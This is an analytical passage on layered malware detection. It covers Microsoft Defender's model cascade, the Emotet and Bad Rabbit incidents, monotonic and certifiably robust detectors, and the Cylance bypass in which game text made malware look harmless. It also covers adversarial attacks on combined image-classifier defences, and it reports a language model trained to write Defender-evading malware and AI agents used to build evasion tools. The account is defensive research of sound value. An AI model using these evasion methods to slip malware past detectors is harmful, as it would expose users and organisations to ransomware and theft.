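The device runs heuristics and a set of small machine-learning models, many of which handle only one type of file, such as PDF documents or Office macros. Microsoft's *Inside out*, an overview from 2019, says they respond in milliseconds. An emulator runs a program in a simulated computer, which can expose code that its author has compressed or scrambled. Other device layers monitor running programs and scan their memory.

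If the device software flags a file as suspicious, it first sends the cloud a description of the file, not the file itself. The description includes what the file did in the emulator, its name and size, its entropy (how random its bytes look) and several kinds of hash. In February 2018, about 30 cloud models evaluated these descriptions in parallel. According to Microsoft, some of them used millions of features, and the company updated most of them daily.

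Stacked ensembles combine the outputs of these models, and the service also applies reputation and allow-list rules before deciding. Reputation rules use what Microsoft knows about a file or the web address it came from. Allow-list rules pass programs that Microsoft considers harmless. This reduces false positives, but an exception can also let malware through, as the Cylance incident showed in 2019. Microsoft does not explain which rules can override the models.

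If the verdict is still uncertain, the device can hold the file and upload a copy. Deep models examine its full content and return a verdict within seconds. Microsoft also runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and records what it changes on the system and which network connections it opens. Another deep model evaluates this behaviour together with the file's content, but the whole process can take minutes. But malware can check whether it is running in a monitored environment and, if so, hide its purpose, as Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*.

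The thirty models are not independent because they all depend on the description that the device software prepares. If a file hides something from the emulator, every cloud model that would have used that information lacks it. The full-file models and the sandbox use different evidence, so they are more likely to catch what the others miss.

### Emotet, February 2018

At 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018, a computer in North Carolina became the first target of a new campaign to spread Emotet, a family of malware aimed at bank customers. A shallow model on the device flagged the malicious file. The model consisted of 20 decision trees. Each tree applied a series of tests to the instructions that the file executed in the emulator, then moved the score towards "clean" or "malware". Microsoft had trained the trees by gradient boosting, which adds one tree at a time to correct the errors of the earlier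 ones.

The device sent a description of the file to the cloud, where at least nine models classified the file as malware, and the cloud sent back an instruction to block it. This exchange takes a fraction of a second. The campaign targeted more than a thousand potential victims in the next 30 minutes, and Microsoft reports that Defender protected all of them. A copy of the file reached the deep models less than a minute after the first encounter, and they identified it as Emotet. The earlier layers had already blocked the file, but customers learned from this identification which malware had targeted them.

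The agreement of nine models on Emotet is weaker evidence for layering than it may seem, because shared mistakes show up only on inputs that some of the models get wrong, as with Knight and Leveson's programs. Readers could tell what the other eight models add to the first only if Microsoft reported how often they catch files that the first misses. The other 21 or so models did not necessarily miss Emotet, since some may have been built for other types of file.

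Microsoft describes a much smaller attack from May 2018, in which fewer than 100 machines, mostly in Canada, received a PDF that led to a fake sign-in page. A device model specialised in PDF files caught it, as did several cloud models. The case suggests that the layers can respond without first learning from a large outbreak. As with Emotet, however, Microsoft chose to publish this success.

### Bad Rabbit, October 2017

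Microsoft's account of an earlier outbreak is more informative because it includes a failure. At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a Defender user in St Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, a new strain of ransomware disguised as an update for the Flash media player. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them.

Defender's device software flagged the file as suspicious and queried the cloud. According to Microsoft, several models there also flagged the file's description as suspicious, but not with a high enough probability to block the file. The cloud service sent the device a command to lock the file and upload a copy. Within seconds, a deep model classified the copy as malware with a probability of 81.6%. The default threshold for blocking was 90%, so Defender released the file and the ransomware ran.

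Eight more users, in Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Bulgaria, became victims while Microsoft's sandbox was still analysing the sample. Microsoft does not report whether any of the nine recovered their files. Once the sandbox had recorded what the ransomware did, a deep model that used the file's content and behaviour gave a 90.7% probability that the file was malicious, just enough for the cloud to start blocking it. When a tenth user, in Ukraine, downloaded the file at 11:31, 14 minutes after the first encounter, Defender blocked it immediately. From then on, the cloud could recognise the file by its hash alone.

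Several layers had therefore flagged Bad Rabbit before it ran on the first computer, but none with enough confidence to block it. Microsoft had set the threshold high to avoid blocking legitimate programs. If the model's scores are accurate probabilities, about 18 of every 100 files that score 81.6% are harmless, and a lower threshold would block those too. Microsoft notes that customers who accept more false positives can choose a stricter setting, which could have protected the first victim.

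The sandbox protected later users but not the first nine. That is a good tradeoff in an outbreak that sends the same file to thousands of people. The sandbox helps much less against an attacker targeting one organisation, because the first victim may be the only one.

Neither case shows how much the layers contribute overall. Microsoft selected both incidents afterwards. It does not report how many attacks got past every layer in the same period, or how the product would have performed with some layers switched off. A controlled comparison would run the same new malware and the same harmless programs through different combinations of layers.

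### What has changed since 2019

Microsoft's documentation as of July 2025 lists almost the same engines as the 2019 overview, in nearly the same words, and repeats the 2019 figure of five billion threats a month. The architecture may be stable, or Microsoft may simply not have revised the text. The documentation does not update the 2018 count of about 30 cloud models.

The main addition is a pair of engines for command lines, the typed instructions that start programs. Attackers can do a lot of damage with legitimate tools already on the computer, such as PowerShell, without bringing in a malicious file for Defender to scan. SaadK (2025) explains in Microsoft's *Block malicious command lines with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that the device blocks clearly malicious commands and sends suspicious ones to the cloud, where a model called CommandLineBerta estimates the probability that they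 are malicious. This applies the same cascade to a new kind of input. It covers attacks that bypass the file scanners but does not add another check on the files themselves.

Microsoft is also testing a much slower kind of analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Debuts AI Agent Able to Reverse Engineer Malware* (2025) describes Project Ire, a prototype that uses language models and software-analysis tools to work out what a program does. In one test, it analysed about 4,000 difficult files that Microsoft's automated systems had not classified.

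According to more recent documentation, the device holds a suspicious file for 10 seconds by default while it waits for the cloud, and administrators can add up to 50 seconds. After that the file can run. Even the full minute would probably have been too short for Bad Rabbit, although the sandbox result may have arrived somewhat before the tenth user's download. In other cases the file opens while the cloud is still analysing its description.

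The later layers also need a copy of the file. By default, Microsoft automatically collects only file types that rarely contain personal data, such as programs, and asks the user before uploading others. If an organisation turns off uploads, the cloud receives only the description of the file, so the full-file models and the sandbox cannot analyse it.

Microsoft's *Specify the cloud protection level* lists several levels of strictness that administrators can choose from, up to one that blocks every unknown program. It warns that the High level can produce more false positives. A US military configuration standard, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must set cloud protection level to High* (2026), nevertheless requires that level. Two organisations with the same product can therefore have quite different miss rates, and a test of one configuration may be a poor guide to how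 the other performs.

### Testing in private and testing under observation

Microsoft argues that the cloud provides room for larger models and also makes it harder for attackers to test their malware in secret. Attackers can test a copy of the device software "without our knowledge all day long", Microsoft wrote in its Emotet report, but to test the cloud models they have to send queries to Microsoft, which can then react. Malware authors used to adjust each new version offline until antivirus products failed to detect it before launching the campaign, and criminal services sold help with this. Microsoft argued in 2019 that the cloud layers force attackers to choose between launching an untested attack and testing it where Microsoft can watch.

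The argument is sound for the device layers. An attacker can find a way past them before contacting the operator, just as with a private copy of SpamAssassin. The cloud layers make the remaining search riskier, but how much riskier depends on several things for which Microsoft has published no measurements.

Microsoft may not notice an attacker's tests, because Defender's users query the cloud billions of times a day and a few hundred test queries are easy to overlook. Details of the computer, its security settings and its location accompany a query and can help Microsoft connect the tests. But Microsoft does not report how many testers it identifies or how soon.

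An attacker may also be able to keep a file from reaching the observed layers in the cloud. In the 2018 design, the device models looked for suspicious characteristics and sent the cloud descriptions of files that had them. If an attacker adjusted a file offline until those models detected nothing suspicious, it might never reach the cloud. Current documentation describes other triggers for a cloud check, including a program's behaviour and the "mark of the web", a label that Windows attaches to downloaded files. These narrow the gap because the attacker has to avoid them as well.

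Attackers can also use their contact with the cloud to corrupt the data its models are trained on. InfoconDB's *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), the abstract of a talk by Microsoft researchers, describes attackers who sent the company false reports in an attempt to make its models classify certain malware as harmless. Nelson's spam experiments had shown how damaging such poisoning can be. The slides from the Black Hat talk describe an episode in early 2017 in which the attackers had guessed some of the main features that Microsoft's model relied on, such as timing, traffic and digital certificates. Microsoft added models that used other features, which the attackers had not thought to imitate, so the combination filtered the fake traffic out of the training data.

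### When testing becomes cheap

Software can now do much of the work of adjusting and testing malware. For a talk at Black Hat in August 2025, Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank trained a language model to write evasive malware. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reported that the malware got past Defender about 8% of the time. The work took about three months and the training cost $1,500 to $1,600, according to Windows Central (2025). The talk's abstract, Core Security's *Training Specialist Models* (2025), describes this kind of specialised training as well suited to small teams and independent researchers.

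An attack with an 8% success rate would be unreliable if each attempt took a skilled person several days. An automated system can make many attempts with little effort, and would succeed about once in every 12 or 13 on average if the attempts are independent. Layers that protect mainly by making attackers work harder therefore lose much of their value against automation. Attackers still risk being noticed, because if the layers they test against report to the vendor, the vendor can study about a dozen failures for each success.

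Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which an attacker used about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* explains that Sophos discovered the operation because a computer in a customer's network raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder. The testing exposed the attacker, much as Microsoft's argument implies. But discovery did not end the attacks, as Sophos also reports that the same attacker later used the test results to deploy ransomware and steal data.

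### Models that ignore harmless features

An operator can also make the attacker's search less productive. Most malware classifiers learn from both suspicious and harmless features, so attackers can pad a malicious file with harmless ones, as spammers did with their emails. A *monotonic model* resists such padding because adding a feature can never lower the file's score.

Incer and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed such models for malware detection in 2018, and Microsoft put its first ones into service late that year. They were a form of logistic regression, which calculates the probability that a file is malicious as

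P(malware) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x is a feature, each w is its weight and b is a constant. Unlike an ordinary model, the monotonic version cannot have negative weights, so adding a feature cannot reduce z.

An ordinary model might add 3 points for code that encrypts files, 2 for packing (compression that hides a program's contents) and 2 for code that deletes backups, and subtract 3 for a trusted digital signature and 2 for text typical of a popular game. These weights are invented for illustration. The model blocks any file that scores above 4. The monotonic model uses the same positive weights but does not count the signature or the game text. It needs a higher threshold, 6, because a threshold of 4 would block legitimate backup software that encrypts and packs files.

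| File | Ordinary model (blocks above 4) | Monotonic model (blocks above 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware that encrypts, is packed and deletes backups | 7, blocked | 7, blocked |
| The same ransomware with a signature and game text | 2, passed | 7, blocked |
| Signed backup software that encrypts and is packed | 2, passed | 5, passed |
| Simpler ransomware that encrypts and is packed | 5, blocked | 5, passed |

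The last row shows why monotonic models catch less malware overall, as Microsoft acknowledges. A signature is useful evidence that a program is legitimate, and a model that ignores signatures is less able to distinguish the backup software from the simpler ransomware. Together, the two models catch all three malicious files in the table. They would still miss the simpler ransomware if its author added a signature, which would lower its ordinary score to 2 and leave its monotonic score at 5.

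Malware signed with trusted certificates is a problem for classifiers. Microsoft names several malware families whose authors obtained such certificates, in many cases by impersonating legitimate businesses. One of them is LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers used against industrial companies in 2019. Microsoft also says its monotonic models would resist the Cylance attack, which added text from a computer game to malicious files.

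By 2019 Microsoft was running three monotonic models alongside its ordinary ones. This is close to what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, because Microsoft identified a particular weakness in its existing models and added others that do not share it. Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotonic models blocked malware that no other model caught. This is the best evidence in its reports that a layer added something the others did not.

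The figure is small compared with the five billion threats a month that Microsoft reported in the same year, though it counts devices, not threats. Microsoft does not give the model's false positive rate or say how many of those files the sandbox would have caught a few minutes later.

Defender as a whole also may not share the monotonic models' resistance to added features. Microsoft feeds their outputs into stacked ensembles along with the ordinary models' outputs. Adding harmless features to a malicious file can still lower the ordinary models' scores, and an ensemble that gives those scores enough weight might let the file through. The figure of 200,000 devices suggests that a monotonic model can sometimes get a file blocked without support from the other models, but not that it always can.

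### Strengthening one detector instead

Microsoft's claim that added features can only increase a monotonic model's score depends on what the features measure. If a model uses the share of suspicious text in a file, an attacker can lower that share from 40% to 20% by adding enough harmless text to double the total. The feature then adds less to the score, even though its weight is positive. A count of suspicious passages would not change. Entropy can also fall when someone pads a file with ordinary text. Microsoft includes entropy in the descriptions that Defender sends to the cloud but does not say which features its monotonic models use.

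Gimenez and colleagues give this condition a mathematical form. Let φ convert a program into features, let f calculate a score from them, and let τ be the threshold for blocking. A detector is robust if, for every program P and every version P′ that the attacker can make from it,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

The attacker cannot turn a detected program into an undetected one, because the attacker's changes can never lower any feature and the score never falls when a feature rises. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic model applied to suitably processed features. The practical problem is therefore to find those features. For example, if an attacker can replace one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count of the first function falls, but the combined count of both stays the same.

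They ran eight automated attacks against detectors for Windows programs, using 200 malicious files that each detector had originally caught. They measured robustness as the share of these files that none of the attacks got past the detector. They measured ordinary detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

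A standard neural network with a widely used set of several thousand features had an AUC of 91.6% and a robustness of 82.0%. A monotonic network with the same features did worse on both, at 87.4% and 71.5%, because the values of many of those features can fall when an attacker adds content. With 40 features the researchers chose by hand to resist such changes, the monotonic network withstood every attack, but its AUC dropped to 69.0%.

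Selecting features automatically offered a better compromise, making a single layer much harder to evade for a moderate loss of accuracy. The researchers compared files before and after known attacks and kept only the features that the attacks had never lowered. A detector made of gradient-boosted trees that used only these features withstood all the attacks and had an AUC of 93.8%. The same kind of detector with the full set of features had an AUC of 97.5% but a robustness of only 75.0%.

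The results apply to the attacks the researchers tried, each limited to 60 seconds per file. The researchers also picked features by hand on the assumption that the attacker lacks the malware's source code. That is plausible for criminals who rent their malware, but the original author can change things that an automatic tool cannot.

Another way to strengthen a detector is to retrain it repeatedly on attacks against its latest version. Lowd and Meek found that retraining worked for spam filters, but their attackers could not query the retrained filters. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker that could query the retrained detector. This automated attacker modified malware until it passed the detector, the researchers retrained the detector on the modified files, and the attacker started again on the new version.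 The detector was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the verdict. The researchers ran the experiment separately on three malware families and measured the share of malicious files that the attacker could get through.

| Malware family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

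One round stopped most of the attacks with Mokes but made little difference with DCRat, where the attacker found other changes that worked. After repeated rounds, almost no attacks succeeded. For Strab, the average number of queries per successful evasion rose from 31 to 3,118. The detectors' accuracy on unmodified files did not fall.

These tests were very small, however. The researchers used 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples per family, and tested on only part of those. The percentages for Strab match a test set of 53 malicious files, which would mean that 1.89% is a single file and that the average of 3,118 queries comes from that one success. With about 50 files, a result of zero is still compatible with a true evasion rate of around 6%. The attacker also used the same tool in every round, so the detectors may have learned to recognise patterns specific to that tool. Defender would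 have to handle thousands of malware families and a far larger variety of legitimate software.

Even if the figures held up at that scale, their importance would depend on where the detector runs. An attacker could query a detector on the device 3,118 times in private, using an automated tool and paying only for computing time. To run the same search against a detector in the cloud, the attacker would have to send Microsoft more than 3,000 versions of one malicious file before one got through.

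## Cylance and the exception that overrode the model

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product made by Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in 2019. Cylance promoted it as an alternative to products that need constant updates. Its main detector was a neural network that ran on the customer's own computer. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the detector examined 4 million features of each file, and Cylance trained it on about a billion malicious and harmless files. It scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless), and users could read the score in the program's log.

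On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that the product treated files as safe if they resembled a particular online game, which Skylight did not name. The product also treated malware as safe if it contained some of the game's text, although the harmful code had not changed.

The researchers had bought a copy of the product, so they could query it privately and get exact scores. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reports that they also studied the program's code and Cylance's patents and public talks. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the project took about a week, including writing it up.

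### Between half and nearly all of the files

Skylight's post, quoted by SearchSecurity, claims success with all of the top 10 malware samples for May 2019 and "close to 90%" of a larger set of 384. For the same 384 files, Vice gives about 84%, and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives over 83%. These lower figures are more specific and probably closer to the actual count. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), gives the reported success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50%.

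Skylight's two results are consistent, because a method that works on 84% of files would succeed on all ten files in a set of ten about one time in six. At a 50% success rate, that would happen about one time in a thousand. Cylance therefore probably used different files or counted successes differently, but it did not publish its tests.

CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. An attacker with a private copy can test files in advance and launch only one that passes. If each file independently had a 50% chance of getting through, an attacker with three pieces of malware would have an 87.5% chance that at least one did.

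The scores also changed a great deal. The score for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545. Skylight also ran the altered malware on a virtual machine with CylancePROTECT active, to see whether the product would react to the files' behaviour. Vice reports that it did not, but doesn't say how many files the researchers ran or which protective features they had switched on.

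### Cylance's objection and its fix

On the day of the announcement, BlackBerry (2019) confirmed that the issue could bypass "the anti-malware component" of the product. Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique could bypass one of the anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and pointed out that the product also had memory defence, script control and device control.

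The objection is correct that some of the altered files were still caught. But Skylight claimed that the same added text worked on most malware without being tailored to each file, and even a 50% success rate supports much of that claim.

To fix the problem, BlackBerry added checks for tampering to the parser, which extracts features from a file. It also changed the model to detect when certain features had a disproportionate influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry updated its cloud scoring first and then sent new software to customers' computers.

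SE Labs, a company that tests security products, tried Skylight's techniques and some others on the updated version at BlackBerry's request. It found that the product caught every altered file, according to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). The announcement does not give the number of files or the false positive rate after the fix. That rate matters because, as Ashkenazy pointed out, Cylance had favoured games to avoid false alarms, and it would be hard to remove the bias without bringing them back.

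CERT/CC expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text and make similar attacks harder to find. It doubted that the patch solved the problem, because the remaining features would "almost certainly" give attackers enough options to evade the model. CERT/CC based this on attacks against image classifiers and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether program files, because of their structure, limit attackers more than images do. Gimenez and colleagues later provided some evidence by getting altered malware past a standard neural network.

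### Blocking and excusing

An operator can add a second component to a detector as either an ordinary layer, which blocks any file that matches its criteria, or an exception, which lets a matching file pass even if the detector has flagged it.

| Detector | Second component | Result if a match blocks | Result if a match excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the file | No match | Blocked | Blocked |
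| Flags the file | Match | Blocked | **Passed** |
| Does not flag it | No match | Passed | Passed |
| Does not flag it | Match | Blocked | Passed |

A component that can only block may add false positives but not misses, because it never lets through a file that the detector would have stopped. An exception can remove false positives, but it can also let through a malicious file that the detector had caught. If the exception applies to every layer, an attacker only has to match it and doesn't have to beat any of the layers.

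The effect on the miss rate is easy to calculate. Let e be the share of harmful files that match the exception, and p the share of the remaining harmful files that the detectors miss. The miss rate of the whole defence is

e + (1 − e)p.

Better detectors reduce p, but the total miss rate can never fall below e. Three independent layers that together miss 0.1% of harmful files would miss about 84% if 84% of the harmful files matched the exception. Tests on existing malware would not reveal this, because e is close to zero until somebody makes malware that resembles the game. In those tests, the exception would seem to reduce false positives without letting more malware through.

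Cylance's exception was not quite this absolute, since files with the game's text added ended up with different scores and about one in six was still flagged. Vice attributes the bypass to extra weight the scoring gave to the favoured programs. The exception therefore worked more like a very large negative term in a weighted sum. The game's text usually outweighed everything else in Cylance's scoring, whereas SpamAssassin caps how much its word model can subtract.

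### How a resemblance can become an exception

A Cylance patent describes one way to build such an exception. Luan, Wolff and Wallace (2019), in *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval*, represent each file as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A boundary divides the space into a malicious side and a clean side. Their method looks for clusters of files on the malicious side that contain no known malware, and draws a region around each cluster. Such a region, which the patent calls a centroid, can be a circle with centre c and radius r. A file x counts as clean, despite being on the malicious side, if

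distance(x, c) ≤ r.

The method checks that the cluster contains no known malware, but an attacker can still alter a file until it falls inside the region. A smaller radius makes the region harder to hit, and the patent proposes splitting regions that are too large. But it also describes centroids that use only the features a cluster's files share. If those features were mostly pieces of the game's text, the malicious features of an altered file might not count at all.

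The patent does not prove that the 2019 product worked this way. Permeh's simpler explanation was that the model had learned what good files look like and may have overestimated how good some of their attributes were. However, BlackBerry's *Use of centroids in the Cylance Engine* confirms that a later version used centroids to adjust the classification of groups of files between updates. Arctic Wolf now sells the successor to CylancePROTECT, and its *Use of centroids in the Aurora Engine* describes the same mechanism. Neither document explains how the regions are protected against imitation.

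### Whether more models would have helped

CERT/CC describes Cylance's detector as an ensemble of models with some unusual design choices that allowed it to make exceptions. If an exception applies to the combined verdict, adding models to the ensemble reduces p but leaves e unchanged. Even a monotonic model, whose score cannot be lowered by adding text, would not help if the exception could cancel its alarm.

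If Permeh's explanation is right, the problem was in what the models had learned. More models trained on the same files and features would probably also learn to associate the game's text with harmless programs. The text would then lower all their scores together, a correlated failure.

A model from another company might have helped somewhat more. Ashkenazy suspected that other products that rely heavily on machine learning would be vulnerable to the same kind of analysis, but probably not to the exact method. If so, an attacker would have to repeat the search for each product. Skylight did not test any others, so this is a guess.

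CERT/CC instead advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and customers to add checks in their networks, web proxies and email servers. An exception in the antivirus product does not apply to those outside checks.

Rules provide a second check on a model only if they can block a file that the model classifies as safe. Permeh said that CylancePROTECT did use signatures and hard-coded heuristics, but that the AI took precedence. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) reports Skylight's view that the flaw lay less in the list of exceptions than in the lack of a second check on the model's conclusion.

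### Why products need exceptions

Detectors without exceptions can produce too many false alarms to be usable. Contestants tried to evade three malware models that Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* calls "naked", because they had no allow or block lists, and unfit for production. One flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000 harmless files, while the other two, both deep-learning models, flagged more than half. The organisers had set the thresholds to catch every malware sample in the contest, so these rates are higher than a vendor would accept. But even 5 in 1,000 would mean 50 false alarms on a computer with 10,000 program files.

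Microsoft gives two other reasons for exceptions: slow computers and programs that conflict with the scanner. It warns that each exception creates "a protection gap" and advises administrators to find the cause of the problem first. They can also send a wrongly flagged file to Microsoft for analysis, which may fix the false alarm for all customers without an exception.

Exceptions that override a detector are common. Cisco's *Override file disposition using custom lists* and Palo Alto Networks' *Manage file execution* explain how administrators can list files that may run whatever the product's own analysis concludes. In Microsoft Defender, an administrator's allow rule for a file overrides a block by the antivirus scanner but not one by application control, a separate feature that lets only approved programs run. Microsoft publishes the full order of precedence, so an administrator can see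 which detections a given exception will override.

An exception does less damage if it cancels only the alarm that caused the problem. If a neural network wrongly flags games, a narrow exception would use the rule

block if (the network flags the file and no exception applies) or another layer flags it.

Malware that imitates a game would then get past the model, but the signatures and behaviour monitoring would still check it. The drawback is that any game that also triggers one of those layers would need another exception.

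### Evidence that an attacker cannot copy

Many products identify an exempt file by its hash. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, changing a single character of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a malicious file whose hash matches that of an existing harmless one. Copying text from the game into malware therefore would not make the malware exempt. CylancePROTECT's successor also has a list of exempt hashes. According to Arctic Wolf's *Restricted and allowed list of file hashes*, a file on it gets the best possible score without going through the model. This exception overrides the model even more completely than the one Skylight exploited, but an attacker cannot trigger it by making malware resemble a listed file.

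Hashes are much less useful for blocking, because an attacker can evade a block list by changing any part of the file. Matching an allow list requires an exact copy of an approved file.

Hashes stop matching whenever the software changes. A consultant writing on urtech.ca had a client whose program generated a new file every time, which made Cylance's hash list useless for it. A popular game with frequent updates poses a similar problem. An exception based on resemblance can cover the next version before anyone has seen it, but it can also cover new malware for the same reason.

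Basing the exception on a digital signature is a compromise. The publisher signs each version with a private key, so an exception for that publisher still works after an update, and copying text from a signed game does not give malware a valid signature. The exception should name the publisher rather than accept any trusted signature, because malware authors have obtained trusted certificates of their own. An attacker would then have to steal the publisher's key or get the publisher to sign the malware.

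File names and folders are weaker evidence. If a scanner skips a folder, anyone who can write to that folder can put malware there without it being scanned. Administrators can limit the damage by applying an exception only to certain devices or for a limited time, as Microsoft allows for its file rules. They can also make exceptions harder to find. Since February 2026, organisations that manage Defender centrally can no longer read its exclusions from a computer's registry, where Windows stores settings, but Microsoft still provides commands that return them.

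Resemblance to a game can still be useful if it does not decide the verdict by itself. Luan and colleagues describe a version of their method in which a file that falls inside a region goes to a more specialised model. A file that looked like a game could go to a model trained to tell real games from imitations. Malware containing a game's text would then get a second check instead of a clean score, but each new version of the game would have to wait for that check too. False alarms would fall only if the specialised model classified games more accurately than the first one.

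## Combining weak detectors of manipulated images

Skylight did not try its altered malware on other companies' models, but researchers have often tested whether an attack on one image model also works on another. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. In an image, the alteration may be a faint pattern that people don't notice but that makes a deep model label a dog as a car.

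To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, so researchers can measure how much an attacker had to change. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, with every value between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), a common measure of *distortion* is

d(x, x′) = √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

Other experiments limit the change to any single value, for example to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Researchers treat distortion as a disadvantage for the attacker, because a heavily distorted image may alert a person or no longer serve its purpose.

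### Three combined defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. Their simulated attacker knew everything about each defence, including the networks' weights. An attacker with the weights can calculate the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and use it to search for an image that the network misclassifies. The search also penalised distortion, to keep the altered image close to the original.

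The experiment used two standard image collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and ships. The researchers took 100 test images from each and attacked those that the network classified correctly.

The first defence was feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues. It runs a network on the original image, on a copy with fewer shades of colour, and on a copy in which a filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Reducing the shades should erase small changes to many pixels, and the filter should erase large changes to a few. If the network's outputs for the three versions differ too much, the system rejects the image. Xu and colleagues had reported that the system correctly accepted or rejected 99.74% of the images in a test set, half of which were altered, but the attacks in that test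 were designed without regard to the defence.

The second defence, by Abbasi and Gagné, combines a general classifier with specialists that each distinguish only some of the categories. It uses 20 specialists for MNIST's ten digits. An image that fools the general classifier should still make the specialists disagree, and a system can reject images on which they do. To attack this defence, He and colleagues picked a wrong digit at random for each image and required every network that could choose that digit to do so. They left out CIFAR-10 because the specialists were too inaccurate on it even without an attack.

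For the third defence, He and colleagues combined three detectors that other researchers had published separately. All three look for signs of alteration. The detector by Gong and colleagues examines the image itself, the one by Metzen and colleagues examines activity in the middle of the classifier, and the one by Feinman and colleagues examines its last hidden layer. Under an any-layer rule, the system rejects an image if

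max(D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x)) > 0,

where each D is a detector's score. An attacker who knows all three can treat this maximum as one more output of a single large network and search against everything at once.

The attacker beat all three combined defences. For the first two, He and colleagues report success on every image. The average distortions were as follows.

| Defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
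|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

On MNIST, attackers needed 23% more distortion to fool the combined squeezing defence than to fool colour reduction, its strongest part, alone. They needed 81% more to fool the specialists than to fool a single classifier, and about 60% more to fool the three detectors than to fool an undefended network.

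The last two increases are weaker evidence of what layering adds than they seem. The 60% increase includes whatever the best detector achieves alone. He and colleagues state that fooling the combination takes nearly as little distortion as fooling the strongest detector, but they give no separate figures. The 81% increase implies a baseline of 1.38, which matches the squeezing experiments, where the attacker accepted any wrong answer. If that is the baseline, part of the increase comes from requiring a particular wrong digit. In the 33 cases where the chosen digit happened to be one that networks often confuse with the true one, the average distortion was 1.86, only 35% above the baseline.

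### What a search can prove

On CIFAR-10, the combined squeezing defence took less distortion to beat than colour reduction alone, but adding the filter can hardly have made the defence weaker. An image passes the combined check only if the network gives nearly the same answer with and without colour reduction, so an image that beats the combined defence will usually fool the colour-reduced network too. The figure of 0.945 for colour reduction alone must therefore be higher than necessary.

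All the distortions in the table are upper bounds, because each is the smallest that one particular search found and a better search might find a smaller one. Colour reduction makes searching harder because a tiny change to a pixel has no effect until the pixel crosses into the next shade, which leaves no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore searched without colour reduction and kept the images that still worked after it was applied. Their attack on the combination also followed the gradient through the filtered copy, which may have led it to better images.

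He and colleagues also tried a second search against the strictest colour reduction on MNIST, which leaves only black and white. It produced an average distortion of 7.49, compared with 3.86 for the first. Running only the second search would have made the defence look almost twice as strong. Although a successful attack proves that an attacker can beat a defence at that distortion, a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor.

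### Transfer between detectors

To find out why combining the three detectors helped so little, He and colleagues built images to fool one detector at a time and tested them on the other two.

| Images built against | Fooled Gong | Fooled Metzen | Fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Nearly every image built against Gong's or Metzen's detector also fooled Feinman's, but only about a fifth of those built against Feinman's fooled either of the others. Adding Feinman's detector to Gong's would catch only 4% of the images built to pass Gong's, while adding Gong's to Feinman's would catch 79% of the images built to pass Feinman's. An attacker who knows that both detectors are in use will therefore build images against Gong's.

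He and colleagues suggest that transfer explains why combining the detectors helps so little. Transfer does explain why Feinman's detector adds little, but it is a weaker explanation for the other two, since about half of the images built against one failed against the other, even though the two designs are similar. An attacker has to search against both at once to beat that pair reliably, which requires detailed knowledge of both. An attacker without that knowledge depends on transfer, and combining the detectors helps an operator more against such an attacker.

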